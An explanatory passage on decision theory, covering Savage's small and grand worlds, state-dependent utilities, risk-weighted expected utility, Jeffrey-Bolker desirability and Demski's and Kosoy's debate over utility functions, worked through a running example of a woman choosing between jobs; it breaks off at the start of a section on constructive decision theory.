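Even if Ana could measure her utilities without error, they would be utilities of very short descriptions. "The post in another city" leaves out the rent there, her future colleagues and the state of the economy. Any of these could make the post better or worse, so she has valued a gamble as if it were a single consequence. She can safely do this in some decisions but not in others.

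### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three sure enjoyments. But the convertible is fragile and will be worth having only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for somewhere warm and scenic. He would buy neither car if he expected illness in the family to cost him a lot soon, and he would prefer almost any durable goods to cash if he feared inflation. Savage concludes that in the decisions people actually analyse, they have to treat acts with uncertain results as sure consequences.

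An agent who left nothing out would make only one decision in her life, choosing a policy for every situation that could arise. Savage compares this to the proverb "Look before you leap" and calls it "utterly ridiculous" when carried that far, since no one can even plan a picnic or play chess that way. People instead confine their attention to a small world, a set of states and consequences that simplifies the fully detailed grand world. Savage could not give general rules for choosing a small world, and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

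He could, however, define how the two are related. A small-world state is a set of grand-world states. "Boom", for example, contains every detailed state in which the economy does well. A small-world consequence is an act in the grand world: "the new post" assigns to each detailed state the life Ana would have in that post if that state were the actual one. A small-world act $f$ assigns one of these consequences to each small-world state. Its expected utility in the grand world is

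$$EU(f) = \sum_c P(f \text{ yields } c)\; E(u_c \mid f \text{ yields } c)$$

where $u_c$ is the utility of consequence $c$, which varies from one detailed state to another, and the last term is its average over the states in which $f$ yields it. The simplified calculation uses the overall average $E(u_c)$ instead. The two calculations agree if the circumstances in which an act yields a consequence are, on average, no better or worse for that consequence than any others.

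### A post that is better in a boom

Suppose Ana works out that the new post would be worth 0.9 to her in a boom and 0.4 in a slump, and thinks each has a probability of 1/2. The new post is then worth 0.65 to her on average. She needs only this average to compare it with her present post, which is worth 0.6, so she should move.

Now suppose she considers two gambles that depend on the economy. Her current job is worth 0.6 and a failed shop is worth 0, however the economy turns out.

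| Gamble | Simplified value | Detailed value |
|---|---|---|
| New post in a slump, failed shop in a boom | 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| Present post in a slump, failed shop in a boom | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |

The simplified calculation ranks the first gamble above the second, but the detailed one reverses the order. The average of 0.65 includes booms, even though the first gamble never gives her the new post in one.

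No one is likely to offer Ana these gambles, but an ordinary plan can have the same structure. Suppose an investor offers to bear the losses if she opens a shop, and she can ask one of the two employers to hold a job for her in case it fails. Her probability of 0.55 that the shop will thrive comes from a probability of 0.8 in a boom and 0.3 in a slump. The probability that there is a boom and the shop fails is therefore 0.1, and the probability that there is a slump and it fails is 0.35. A thriving shop is worth 1 in either case.

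If her present employer holds her job, the plan is worth 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82. With the new post instead, the plan is worth slightly more in the simplified calculation, 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.65 ≈ 0.84. In the detailed calculation it is worth only 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.78, because shops tend to fail when the new post is worth least, so she should ask her present employer to hold her job.

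The size of the mistake follows from the formula for expected utility. If an act yields $c$ in the event $B$, the simplified calculation overstates the contribution of $c$ by

$$P(B)\,\big[E(u_c) - E(u_c \mid B)\big].$$

This is the negative of the covariance between the utility of $c$ and the occurrence of $B$. For the first gamble, it is 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.4) = 0.125. For the plan with the new post, it is about 0.06, which is more than that plan's lead in the simplified calculation.

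### What a simplified preference commits an agent to

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, credit the philosopher James Joyce with the point that expected utility theory, suitably formulated, gives the same answer at any level of detail. This requires only that the utility of a coarse outcome equal the weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes it contains.

A preference between coarse outcomes therefore commits an agent to a view about their more detailed versions. If Ana values the new post at 0.65, its value in a boom and its value in a slump must average 0.65, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she values the post at 0.8 in a boom and 0.4 in a slump, and thinks the two equally likely. These average 0.6, so she has to revise the 0.65, one of the finer values or her probability of a boom, but the requirement does not determine which. The 0.65 may be the more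 reliable judgement, since she may have a clearer sense of the job as a whole than of how she would feel about it in a slump.

Averaging is harmless if the weights fit the gamble in which the outcome appears. The mistake is to use the same average in every gamble. If the shop fails, the probability of a slump is 0.35/0.45, or 7/9, so the new post is worth 7/9 × 0.4 + 2/9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.51. With 0.51 in place of 0.65, the short calculation gives the correct 0.78. But Savage's model gives a consequence the same utility wherever it occurs, so Ana can use both 0.65 and 0.51 only if she describes the post after a failed shop as a different consequence.

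A coarse description can also hide later choices. Savage observes that a cash prize is an opportunity to choose among many purchases, and proposes to represent such a prize by the best act it makes available. If Ana could return to her old post in a slump, her best act might be to move and plan to return if a slump came. Moving would then be worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, but a single value of 0.65 for the new post would leave out the option to return.

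### When the small world gets the probabilities right

Savage calls a small world a microcosm if it satisfies his seven postulates and yields the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world. If the agent's preferences in the grand world satisfy the postulates, then P1 (preferences are complete and transitive), P2 (states in which two acts have the same consequence do not affect the preference between them) and P7 also hold in a small world with finitely many consequences. P5 only requires her to prefer one consequence to another. P6 requires very unlikely events, which she can supply by adding enough coin tosses.

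Ana's small world violates the other two. P3 fails because her ranking of the two posts changes if she supposes there is a slump. P4 fails because the event she would rather bet on depends on the prize. When the prize is the new post and losing means a failed shop, she would rather bet on a boom, which makes the gamble worth 0.45 instead of 0.20. When the prize is her present post, she doesn't care which event she bets on. Looking for such conflicts could show her that her description of the new post is too coarse.

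This check can miss the problem, however. Suppose Ana leaves out her present post and considers only gambles between the new post and a failed shop. She prefers the new post in a boom and in a slump, so P3 holds, and P4 always holds when there are only two consequences. With enough coin tosses for P6, her small world satisfies every postulate. But the probabilities that Savage's method derives from it are wrong. If $h$ is the better consequence and $g$ the worse, the derived probability of an event $B$ is

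$$Q(B) = \frac{P(B)\;E(u_h - u_g \mid B)}{E(u_h - u_g)}.$$

For a boom, this is 0.5 × 0.9/0.65 ≈ 0.69, so Ana bets as if she were 69% confident of a boom when she is only 50% confident. Savage calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies the postulates but the probabilities inferred from its bets might differ from the agent's actual ones in this way.

The wrong probability does no harm as long as Ana stays within this small world. For example, she values a gamble in which she gets the new post in a slump and a failed shop otherwise at 0.31 × 0.65 ≈ 0.20, which is correct. Savage proves that in any pseudo-microcosm, the average utilities and the derived probabilities together rank the acts correctly. But Ana can go wrong if she uses the 0.69 probability of a boom elsewhere. She would value a gamble in which she keeps her present post in a boom and gets a failed shop otherwise at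 about 0.42, when it is worth 0.30.

The derived probabilities are correct exactly when

$$E(u_h - u_g \mid B) = E(u_h - u_g)$$

for every small-world event $B$ with a probability above zero. In words, finding out that $B$ has occurred must not change the expected gap between the two consequences. The consequences may still vary in value. If a slump made every outcome worse by 0.25, including the failed shop, the gaps would stay the same and the simplified ranking would be correct. In a pseudo-microcosm, Savage shows, it is enough to check one pair of consequences with different average utilities.

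He was not satisfied with this condition, because an agent apparently cannot check it without thinking about the grand world in detail. Two consequences would meet it if each had the same value in every detailed state, but he admitted that the idea of such a consequence also relies heavily on the grand world. He thought there was little danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm, though the lack of a usable test was a reason for caution. The danger may be greater than he thought, since Ana's example needs only two consequences and an event that affects one of them.

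Savage is more confident about lotteries. The number on a ticket drawn from a drum usually makes no difference to anyone's life except through the prizes, so it is independent of how much the prizes are worth. Similarly, the color of the ball drawn from Ana's urn is independent of the economy, so a standard gamble would correctly give the new post a utility of 0.65. This is a good reason to measure utilities with an urn, but it does not justify using the 0.65 in gambles that depend on the economy.

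### Utilities that vary with the state

Economists call a utility state-dependent if the same consequence is worth more in some states than in others. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. He imagined a man whose wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man would rather win $100 if she survives than if a coin lands heads, because the money would mean much less to him if she died. Under Savage's method, this preference would imply that he thinks she will probably survive. If the money would be worth half as much to him without her, the derived probability of her survival is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3.

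Savage replied that such difficulties were serious, but that he would live with them until someone found a better theory. He preferred to describe consequences so that their value did not depend on the state, even if this meant imagining that the wife died and her husband still had her back in good health. Constant acts require other impossible combinations like this one.

We can't determine what the man believes from his choices, because a state's probability and the utilities in that state affect expected utility only through their product. Someone who thinks a boom has a probability of 0.69 and values the new post at 0.65 in both a boom and a slump would agree with Ana about every gamble between the new post and a failed shop. They would still agree if we added more consequences, as long as we adjusted the second person's utilities in the same way.

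Someone eliciting Ana's probabilities therefore has to assume that the gap in utility between at least one pair of consequences does not depend on the state. Gaifman and Liu's method needs the same assumption about its reference consequences, which for their traveller could be staying at home and having a friend drive her to the city. If the drive would be less pleasant in a storm, the gap would be smaller in a storm, and the method would understate how likely she thinks a storm is. She could notice this by thinking about the drive. Savage would not have liked that remedy, since he wanted decisions between acts, not introspection, to determine preferences.

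### Dependence that looks like an attitude to risk

An observer who knows the chances in Ana's gambles, but not that the new post depends on the economy, could also misread her choices. Ana prefers the new post to her present one. She is then offered two gambles, each with a 0.5 chance of one of the posts and a failed shop otherwise. When the outcome of both gambles depends on whether there is a slump, she prefers the gamble with her present post. These preferences seem to violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The observer might conclude that Ana is irrational or has an unusual attitude to risk, although she is maximising expected utility in the detailed problem.

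In *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, Bordley and Hazen (1992) find that Savage's axioms support maximising expected utility in a small world only if lotteries in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. Without that assumption, the axioms lead to a nonlinear rule, under which a gamble's value is not simply the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Several rivals to expected utility are special cases of this rule, including Chew's weighted linear utility, Bell's model of elation and disappointment, and a model by Allais based on the mean and variance.

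Some apparent departures from expected utility may therefore be reasonable responses to connections that the modeller left out. This explanation is more plausible for choices about jobs, insurance or investments than for choices about dice, which are unconnected to the rest of a person's life. Whoever is eliciting Ana's utilities can test it by offering her the same chances, but with the outcome decided by a draw from an urn. If her preference for the present-post gamble disappears, it probably arose from the gamble's connection with the economy.

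### Why caution makes simplifying harder

If Ana really is cautious about risk, using an urn will not solve the problem. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. As before, suppose the weight is the square of that probability.

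Thoma and Weisberg consider a gamble with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 2. Its risk-weighted value is (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. If we combine the two lower outcomes into one, the combined outcome is an even chance of 0 or 1, which has a risk-weighted value of 1/4. The simplified gamble then gives a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, so its risk-weighted value is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Combining the outcomes changes the gamble's risk-weighted value, because its worst outcome is now less bad but more likely, while its expected utility stays at 1.

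The same thing can happen to Ana. Suppose the utilities in the boom-and-slump example are her true ones. With squared probabilities, the new post is worth 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.525 on its own, so she should keep her present post. Now she considers a coin toss, independent of the economy, that will give her a thriving shop on heads and one of the two posts on tails.

| Post on tails | Value if the post is a single outcome | Value with boom and slump separate |
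|---|---|---|
| New post | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Present post | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the first column, the new post counts as a sure 0.525, and Ana would choose the coin toss with her present post. In the second column, its 0.9 and 0.4 count separately, and she would choose the coin toss with the new post. The coin toss reduces the chance of the worst outcome, a slump in the new post, from one in two to one in four, so a cautious agent minds it less. Even though the coin does not depend on the economy, no single number for the new post gives the right answer in both decisions.

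For this reason, Buchak applies her theory only to final outcomes, whose value to the agent does not depend on anything further. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this undermines one of the theory's main attractions, its explanation of a pattern of choices discovered by Allais. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utilities for the three sums make both choices maximise expected utility. But if nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, squaring the probabilities gives the preferred option the higher value both times, with 1 against 0.9901 in the first choice and 0.02 against 0.0121 in the second.

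Someone with $1 million may still fall ill, lose a lawsuit or see a crash wipe out the money. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each sum with a bell curve of possible utilities centred on its original value, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The "sure" million is then worth about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900, so the theory recommends the gamble. They tried raising probabilities to powers between 1 and 10, and none produced both of the usual preferences. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 do, but the agent would have to be almost completely certain that nothing in her life would go wrong badly enough to cancel out the benefit of the million.

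In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) objects to the bell curves. She argues that a million dollars makes the worst outcomes much less likely, so its utilities should cluster near the top, with a long, thin tail of bad outcomes. Without the money, they should cluster near the bottom, with a thin tail of good ones. She also thinks that for most people, $5 million is worth less than twice as much as $1 million. With these changes, squaring the probabilities can produce the usual preferences without making the agent so certain. She admits that these assumptions are speculative, because no one really knows how people who make these choices view the money.

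Her other reply is that people should treat the sums in the thought experiment as final outcomes. If they do, her theory captures their reasoning. If they think about illness and lawsuits instead, they are applying sound reasoning to the wrong case. This seems a fair defence of the theory as a standard of rationality, but Ana cannot use it when she thinks about a real job, because the job's value depends on the economy.

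Buchak agrees that her theory is not meant for small worlds, and regards it as a merit that the agent must consider what ultimately matters to her. This is demanding for a bounded agent. Thoma and Weisberg suggest that even someone who accepts Buchak's standard would do better to maximise ordinary expected utility when she simplifies. Buchak holds that, given plausible assumptions, the two theories recommend nearly the same choices in the grand world, and simplification does not distort expected utility in the same way.

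Alternatively, an agent could decide for herself where to stop and treat anything further as irrelevant. Thoma and Weisberg find this view in the work of the philosopher Edward McClennen. If Ana did this, then under a cautious rule she would move if she thought of the new post as a single outcome worth 0.65, but stay if she thought of it as a boom or a slump. Thoma and Weisberg doubt that many decision theorists would accept a rule under which the choice depends so much on how the outcome is described.

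### Building and revising a small world

An expected utility maximiser also has to decide how much detail to include. Laskey and Lehner (1994), in *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds*, treat building and revising a small world as a decision one level above the decision that the small world is for. Refining a consequence, like asking another question about preferences, may not be worth the effort.

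Ana can sometimes tell in advance that a refinement will not change her choice. If the utility of a consequence averages $m$ and never falls below $l$, the simplified calculation can overstate its contribution by at most $P(B)(m - l)$. In her plan to open a shop, the simplified calculation favored the new post over her present one as a fallback by about 0.02. If the economy could lower the new post's value by only 0.02, the calculation could overstate the plan by at most 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.009, which is less than that lead, so she could ignore the economy. But a slump lowers the new post's value by 0.25, which raises the limit to about 0.11, more than the lead, so she needs to think about when shops fail.

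Savage believed that an agent can usually enlarge a small world until it satisfies his postulates, without overwhelming difficulty. Ana would replace "the new post" with two consequences, the post in a boom and the post in a slump, which removes the conflicts with P3 and P4. But under Savage's full theory, she would then have to rank an act that gives her the boom version of the post during a slump, which is another impossible combination.

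Some acts need more detail than others. *Subjective Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"* models an agent who creates a small world for each situation. She includes only the events that seem relevant to the act she is considering, and places each small world within a common grand world. Ana could then include the economy when she assessed the new post and leave it out when she assessed her present one.

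The decision analyst Simon French has proposed working with several small worlds in parallel, each built around a different scenario. In a boom world, Ana's new post has a utility of 0.9, and in a slump world it has a utility of 0.4, while her present post has a utility of 0.6 in both. Keeping the worlds separate shows her why she finds the choice hard, even if she has no exact probability for a boom. It doesn't settle the choice, because neither post is better in both worlds. But she should move if the probability of a boom is above 0.4, and she may find it easier to judge whether it is than to give an exact figure.

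### Whether the theory applies outside small worlds

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that Bayesian decision theory is the rational way to choose only in small worlds. In this theory, an agent maximises expected utility and updates her probabilities with Bayes' rule when she learns something. Binmore compares it to Euclidean geometry, which works well in a field but fails for large triangles on the earth's surface.

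Binmore begins by noting that Savage's axioms require an agent's decisions to be consistent with each other, but don't require her beliefs to be accurate. Consistency alone seems a weak reason to follow a theory. Physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, even though they conflict where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain. Binmore thinks consistency is valuable when an agent achieves it by examining her own judgements. She considers what she would believe after each thing she might learn, looks for conflicts and revises her first reactions until they are consistent. Savage did something similar when he learned that his answers to Allais's choices were inconsistent and changed them. In a large world, an agent cannot finish this process because she cannot consider everything she might learn. Binmore therefore thinks she would be foolish not to reconsider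 when something surprising happens.

Binmore cites Savage in support of the restriction. Binmore's argument may still be right, but Savage supports it less than Binmore suggests. Binmore quotes the phrase "utterly ridiculous", which Savage uses about planning a whole life in every detail. Savage then says that "Look before you leap" is still the right principle to study, because people handle larger problems by isolating small worlds in which they can follow it. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore also describes the second half of Savage's book as an attempt at a different theory for large worlds. In his 1971 preface, Savage describes it as an attempt to justify standard statistical methods using personal probability, and admits that it largely failed.

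Borhani and Green (2018), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*, reach a narrower restriction by studying the form of evidence. Suppose someone tosses two coins and tells an agent only that at least one landed heads, or only that at least one landed tails. A report that there was one of each would be more specific than either. The possible reports therefore do not form a tree, in which each body of evidence can directly follow from only one less specific one. Borhani and Green prove that an agent's plan for responding to evidence can obey a version of Savage's sure-thing principle without fitting any probabilities and utilities, but not if the evidence forms a tree. They conclude that maximising expected utility is sound in a fairly wide class of situations, but is not part of what it means to choose rationally.

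A more radical criticism is that there may be no grand-world preferences for a small world to match if people form their preferences only when asked. In that case, agreement between Ana's 0.65 and her finer values would not show that she had discovered the right answer.

*The small world's problem is everyone's problem* (Greco, 2023) defends probabilistic decision theory against supporters of Conviction Narrative Theory, a psychological theory on which people facing great uncertainty use stories about what will happen to help them choose. Greco accuses these supporters of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic theories for failing to handle grand-world problems but praise their own theory for how it handles small-world ones. Stories also leave things out. For example, someone who pictures a happy life in a new city may leave out the slump.

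The charge is harder to make against Binmore, who admits that no one has a formal model of how an agent should rethink her beliefs after a surprise. He thinks Bayesian decision theory may be as good a modelling tool as any, and denies only that it is the one rational way to make every decision. Ana could agree with him and still calculate, because if she went by her feelings about the two fallback jobs, she would be just as likely to forget that shops tend to fail in slumps.

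## Valuing propositions instead of complete worlds

In Savage's model, Ana could value the new post at 0.65 on its own and at 0.51 as a fallback only if she treated it as two different consequences. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without a separate list of consequences. Every proposition that Ana can consider, such as "I take the new post" or "there is a slump", has both a probability and a utility, which Jeffrey called its desirability. The mathematician Ethan Bolker later supplied axioms for the theory.

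### Averaging over the ways a proposition could be true

If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.4 chance that she will take the new post, and that a boom and a slump are equally likely if she does. Then "I take the new post and there is a boom" has probability 0.2 and utility 0.9, and "I take the new post and there is a slump" has probability 0.2 and utility 0.4. "I take the new post" is true if either of these is true, so its utility is (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4)/0.4 = 0.65.

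The same formula gives "My shop fails and I take the new post" a utility of about 0.51, because a slump is more likely if the shop has failed. Ana can keep both utilities because they apply to different propositions.

### Why Ana needs no list of worlds

Ana can judge "I take the new post" as a whole and give it a utility of 0.65, without valuing every complete world in which she takes it and then averaging. A complete world would settle every detail of her life in the new city, down to the colour of her front door. If she later considers a boom and a slump separately, her three utilities must satisfy the formula, but the formula doesn't make any of them more basic than the others.

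Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with one of Savage's consequences, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does, she might drown. How much she values the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp is, and how much she values swimming and getting cramp depends on how likely she thinks she would then be to drown. In Bolker's version of the theory, one can always split a proposition further like this, so no proposition has a utility independent of the agent's beliefs.

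Jeffrey's agent also never has to rank the impossible gambles that Savage's theory requires, such as one that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. She combines propositions only with "or", and each keeps the probability she actually gives it. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this his theory's main advantage.

### Splitting an option into versions

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses the framework to model a bounded agent who has considered only some of the propositions that an ideal agent would. She can refine an option by splitting it into more specific versions. In the model, her current utility for an option must equal the utility she expects it to have after she refines it. If Ana expected the new post to look worse after she thought about the details, she should already value it at less than 0.65.

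They prove that refining one's best option has a positive expected value if it takes no time or effort and the refined versions might differ in value. Suppose Ana could live in the city centre or in a suburb. She is sure that one would make the post worth 0.75 and the other 0.55, but she would have to think to find out which. If she takes the post without thinking and is equally likely to end up in either area, its expected value is 0.65. If she thinks first, she can choose the better area and get 0.75. When thinking takes time or effort and she expects each refinement to gain her less than the last, she should continue until she expects the next one to gain her less than the time and effort are worth.

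Ana gets this benefit only if she can choose between the versions. She cannot choose the economy, so splitting the post into a boom version and a slump version would not help her in this way. The benefit also shrinks if she would have found the better version anyway. If she expects to look round both areas before renting a flat, "I take the new post" is already worth nearly 0.75.

*Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (2024) explores ranking descriptions by their extreme cases instead of their averages. For example, an agent who expects that she or an ally will choose how a description comes true could rank it by its best case. Jeffrey's agent would reach nearly the same ranking by averaging, because she would be nearly certain of the best case.

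### Bolker's axioms

Bolker derives probabilities and utilities from preferences between propositions. These preferences must be complete, transitive and, in a technical sense, continuous. They must also satisfy an averaging axiom, which applies to any propositions A and B that cannot both be true. If A is better than B, "A or B" must rank strictly between them, and if they are equally good, "A or B" must be as good as either. This axiom is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which covers mixtures with any probabilities.

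The remaining axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for comparing probabilities. Suppose Ana has applied to firms in Leeds and York and will hear from at most one of them. She would find the two offers equally good, and hearing from neither worse. The test is whether she would rather learn that "Leeds or neither" is true or that "York or neither" is. If she prefers the first, she must think the Leeds offer more likely, since a likelier offer raises the average more. Impartiality requires that if the test shows two equally good propositions to be equally likely when combined with one third proposition, it does so with any other. As Broome points out, this requirement makes sense only to someone who already expects utilities to average, and Savage's P4 has the same weakness.

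Bolker's proof also needs an enormous set of propositions. The set must contain the negation of every proposition in it and, for any group of its propositions, however large, the proposition that at least one of them is true. It must also be atomless, which means that one can split every proposition that isn't a contradiction into two more specific ones. Each such proposition must have a probability above zero, since otherwise joining it to a better one with "or" would leave the better one's value unchanged, which would violate the averaging axiom.

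No bounded agent has preferences over all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a weaker requirement to Jeffrey, that the agent could coherently fill the gaps in her preferences. This is more reasonable, but it makes her utilities less precise.

### What the preferences leave open

Even a complete ranking of all these propositions does not determine the agent's probabilities. Let T be a proposition that is true whatever happens, such as "there will be a boom or there won't". If P and U fit her preferences, Bolker's uniqueness theorem implies that the alternatives that also fit are exactly those of the form

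$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\big(cU(A) + d\big), \qquad U'(A) = \frac{aU(A) + b}{cU(A) + d},$$

where $ad - bc > 0$, $cU(T) + d = 1$, and $cU(A) + d > 0$ for every proposition A in the ranking. The first condition preserves the order of the utilities, the second makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the third keeps them positive. Savage's theory allows only the case where $c = 0$ and $d = 1$, in which the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and unit of utility can change.

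Suppose that T has utility 0.5 for Ana, and take $a = 1.4$, $b = 0$, $c = 0.8$ and $d = 0.6$.

| Proposition | Original utility | Alternative utility |
|---|---|---|
| I open a shop and it fails | 0 | 0 |
| I open a shop | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| I keep my present post | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| I take the new post | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| I open a shop and it thrives | 1 | 1 |

Both columns have the same ranking, zero and unit. But in the alternative, Ana's probability that her shop would thrive is 0.74 instead of 0.55, and we couldn't tell which is right from any of her preferences between propositions. If the best outcome for her is a chain of shops, valued at 1.25, and the worst is bankruptcy, valued at −0.25, her preferences fit any probability between about 0.20 and 0.86.

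The theory's main advantage, that it needs no preferences about artificial gambles, also causes the looseness. Savage can compare the probabilities of a thriving and a failed shop by attaching the same prize to each, but Jeffrey's agent has no preferences about such gambles. Bolker's test compares the probabilities of propositions that are already equally good, and a transformation multiplies all of those probabilities by the same factor, so the comparison stays the same.

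Uniqueness returns if the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. If they have no upper limit, a negative $c$ would make some probabilities negative, and if they have no lower limit, so would a positive $c$. That leaves $c = 0$, as in Savage's theory. Savage's theory rules out unlimited utilities, because his agent could otherwise combine better and better prizes into a gamble with infinite expected utility, as in the St. Petersburg paradox. Jeffrey's agent cannot pick the probabilities that such a gamble needs. But Broome finds it unclear what in someone's preferences would make her utilities unlimited in both directions, and calls Jeffrey's criterion "intuitively opaque". A finite list of the agent's answers could not establish that her utilities are unlimited either.

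A bounded agent can remove the looseness more easily by judging directly which propositions are more probable. A comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post that compares Savage with Jeffrey, notes this option and describes the looseness as a built-in form of imprecision. One such judgement can be enough. Suppose Ana imagines a coin toss that brings a thriving shop on heads and a failed one on tails, and judges the two results equally likely. The alternative in the table would make heads more than twice as likely as tails, so her judgement rules it out, along with every other alternative in which $c$ is not zero. But she did not derive this judgement from her preferences, so someone who wants preferences to define probabilities cannot accept the remedy.

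### Good news and good decisions

In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of a proposition measures how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. This can differ from how much reason the agent has to make it true. Broome describes a prisoner's dilemma between you and a twin who thinks much as you do. If you both act nice, you each get 5, and if you both act nasty, you each get 1. If only one of you acts nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the other gets 0. If your twin is 90% likely to act as you do, "I act nice" has utility 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and "I act nasty" has utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't influence your twin's, and you get more by acting nasty whatever your twin does.

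Most people conclude that you should act nasty, which counts against Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions. Broome thinks the theory still holds as a theory of value, because it would be better for you if you acted nice, and you would be right to be pleased to learn that you will. The problem does not affect Ana's choice between posts as long as that choice is not evidence about the economy.

Another objection is to agents assigning probabilities to their own acts, such as Ana's 0.4 chance of taking the post. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi held that these probabilities have no sensible interpretation, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them. To value a single act, at least, Ana needs only the probabilities of what would happen if she did it, because the probability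 of the act itself cancels out.

### Demski's case against utility functions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski uses Jeffrey's theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function assigns a number to every world. The function must also be computable, meaning that a program can take a description of any world and a margin of error, output the world's utility to within that margin, and stop.

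If worlds were described as arrangements of particles, someone who cares about beauty would need a utility function that could detect beauty in those arrangements. Demski prefers to start with the propositions an agent can think about, so that propositions about tables and chairs are as basic as those about quarks. The agent can value these propositions directly, without assuming that complete worlds exist. Bolker's axioms exclude complete worlds, since more detail can always be added to a proposition.

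Demski shows how restrictive computability is with a button that an agent may press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, however late she does it, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write her future as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day she presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program can read the string and print 10 when it finds a 1. If the string contains only zeros, the program should print −10, but however many zeros it has read, a 1 could still follow. If it printed −10 after a million zeros, it would give the wrong answer for a future in which she presses the button the next day. So no program can compute this utility function.

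The expected utility can still be easy to compute. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. After $n$ days without a press, the remaining days have a total probability of $1/2^{n+1}$, against 1/2 for never. The probability that she will ever press the button is then $1/(2^n + 1)$, and her expected utility is

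$$\frac{20}{2^n + 1} - 10.$$

This starts at 0, falls to about −3.3 after one day and −6 after two, and gets closer and closer to −10. She can update it every day without knowing how the string continues. (An agent who acted on these numbers would press the button immediately, since that is worth 10.)

Demski acknowledges that more complicated probabilities could make the expectation very hard to compute. He would also replace Bolker's axioms with logical induction, which lets an agent revise her expectations in any way that does not make her too easy to exploit with a Dutch book.

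### Kosoy's objections

In a review of Demski's post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that an agent's values should not depend on a theory of physics that the agent may later give up. But Kosoy thinks Jeffrey's framework offers at best a hint of a solution. Someone still has to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change the utilities of those propositions, and then prove that the result is useful. Kosoy also thinks the framework is unnecessary, because Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the problem and keeps a utility function, though it has its own drawbacks.

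Bayes' rule answers part of this objection. If Ana learns that there is a slump and updates by this rule, the utility of "I take the new post" becomes 0.4, which was previously the utility of "I take the new post and there is a slump". However, the rule is an addition to Bolker's axioms, and it only works for propositions she has already considered.

Kosoy also doubts that expectations will often be computable when the utility function isn't, and changes the button example to show why. Suppose coin tosses generate a random computer program, and the agent presses the button on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. She can calculate the probability of a press on any given day, since only finitely many programs can halt by then. But the probability that she ever presses it is the probability that a random program halts. This number, called Chaitin's constant, is uncomputable, and so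 is her expected utility.

A defender of Demski could reply that the agent does not need the exact probability. As she runs programs for longer, she will find more that halt, which raises the lower limit on the probability, and she can keep revising her estimate so that it never falls below this limit. That seems sensible for a bounded agent, but she has no general method for finding out how close her estimate is to the true probability. Valuing propositions therefore allows an agent to have computable expectations without a computable utility function, but does not guarantee that her expectations will be computable.

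Demski later admitted setting up a "false dichotomy" by combining several points. Two of those points are that an agent can assign probabilities directly to propositions and that she can do the same with utilities. Neither depends on computability, so Kosoy's button example does not affect them. Both are also compatible with having a utility function. Anyone who has one can find a proposition's utility by averaging over the worlds in which it is true, but Ana does not need one.

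### Starting from descriptions of options

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) specify a language. Their agent has finitely many yes-or-no questions about the world, called tests, and finitely many basic options. She can combine them into conditional options, such as "if there is a boom, take the new post; otherwise, keep the present one". Options are pieces of text, with no states or consequences attached.

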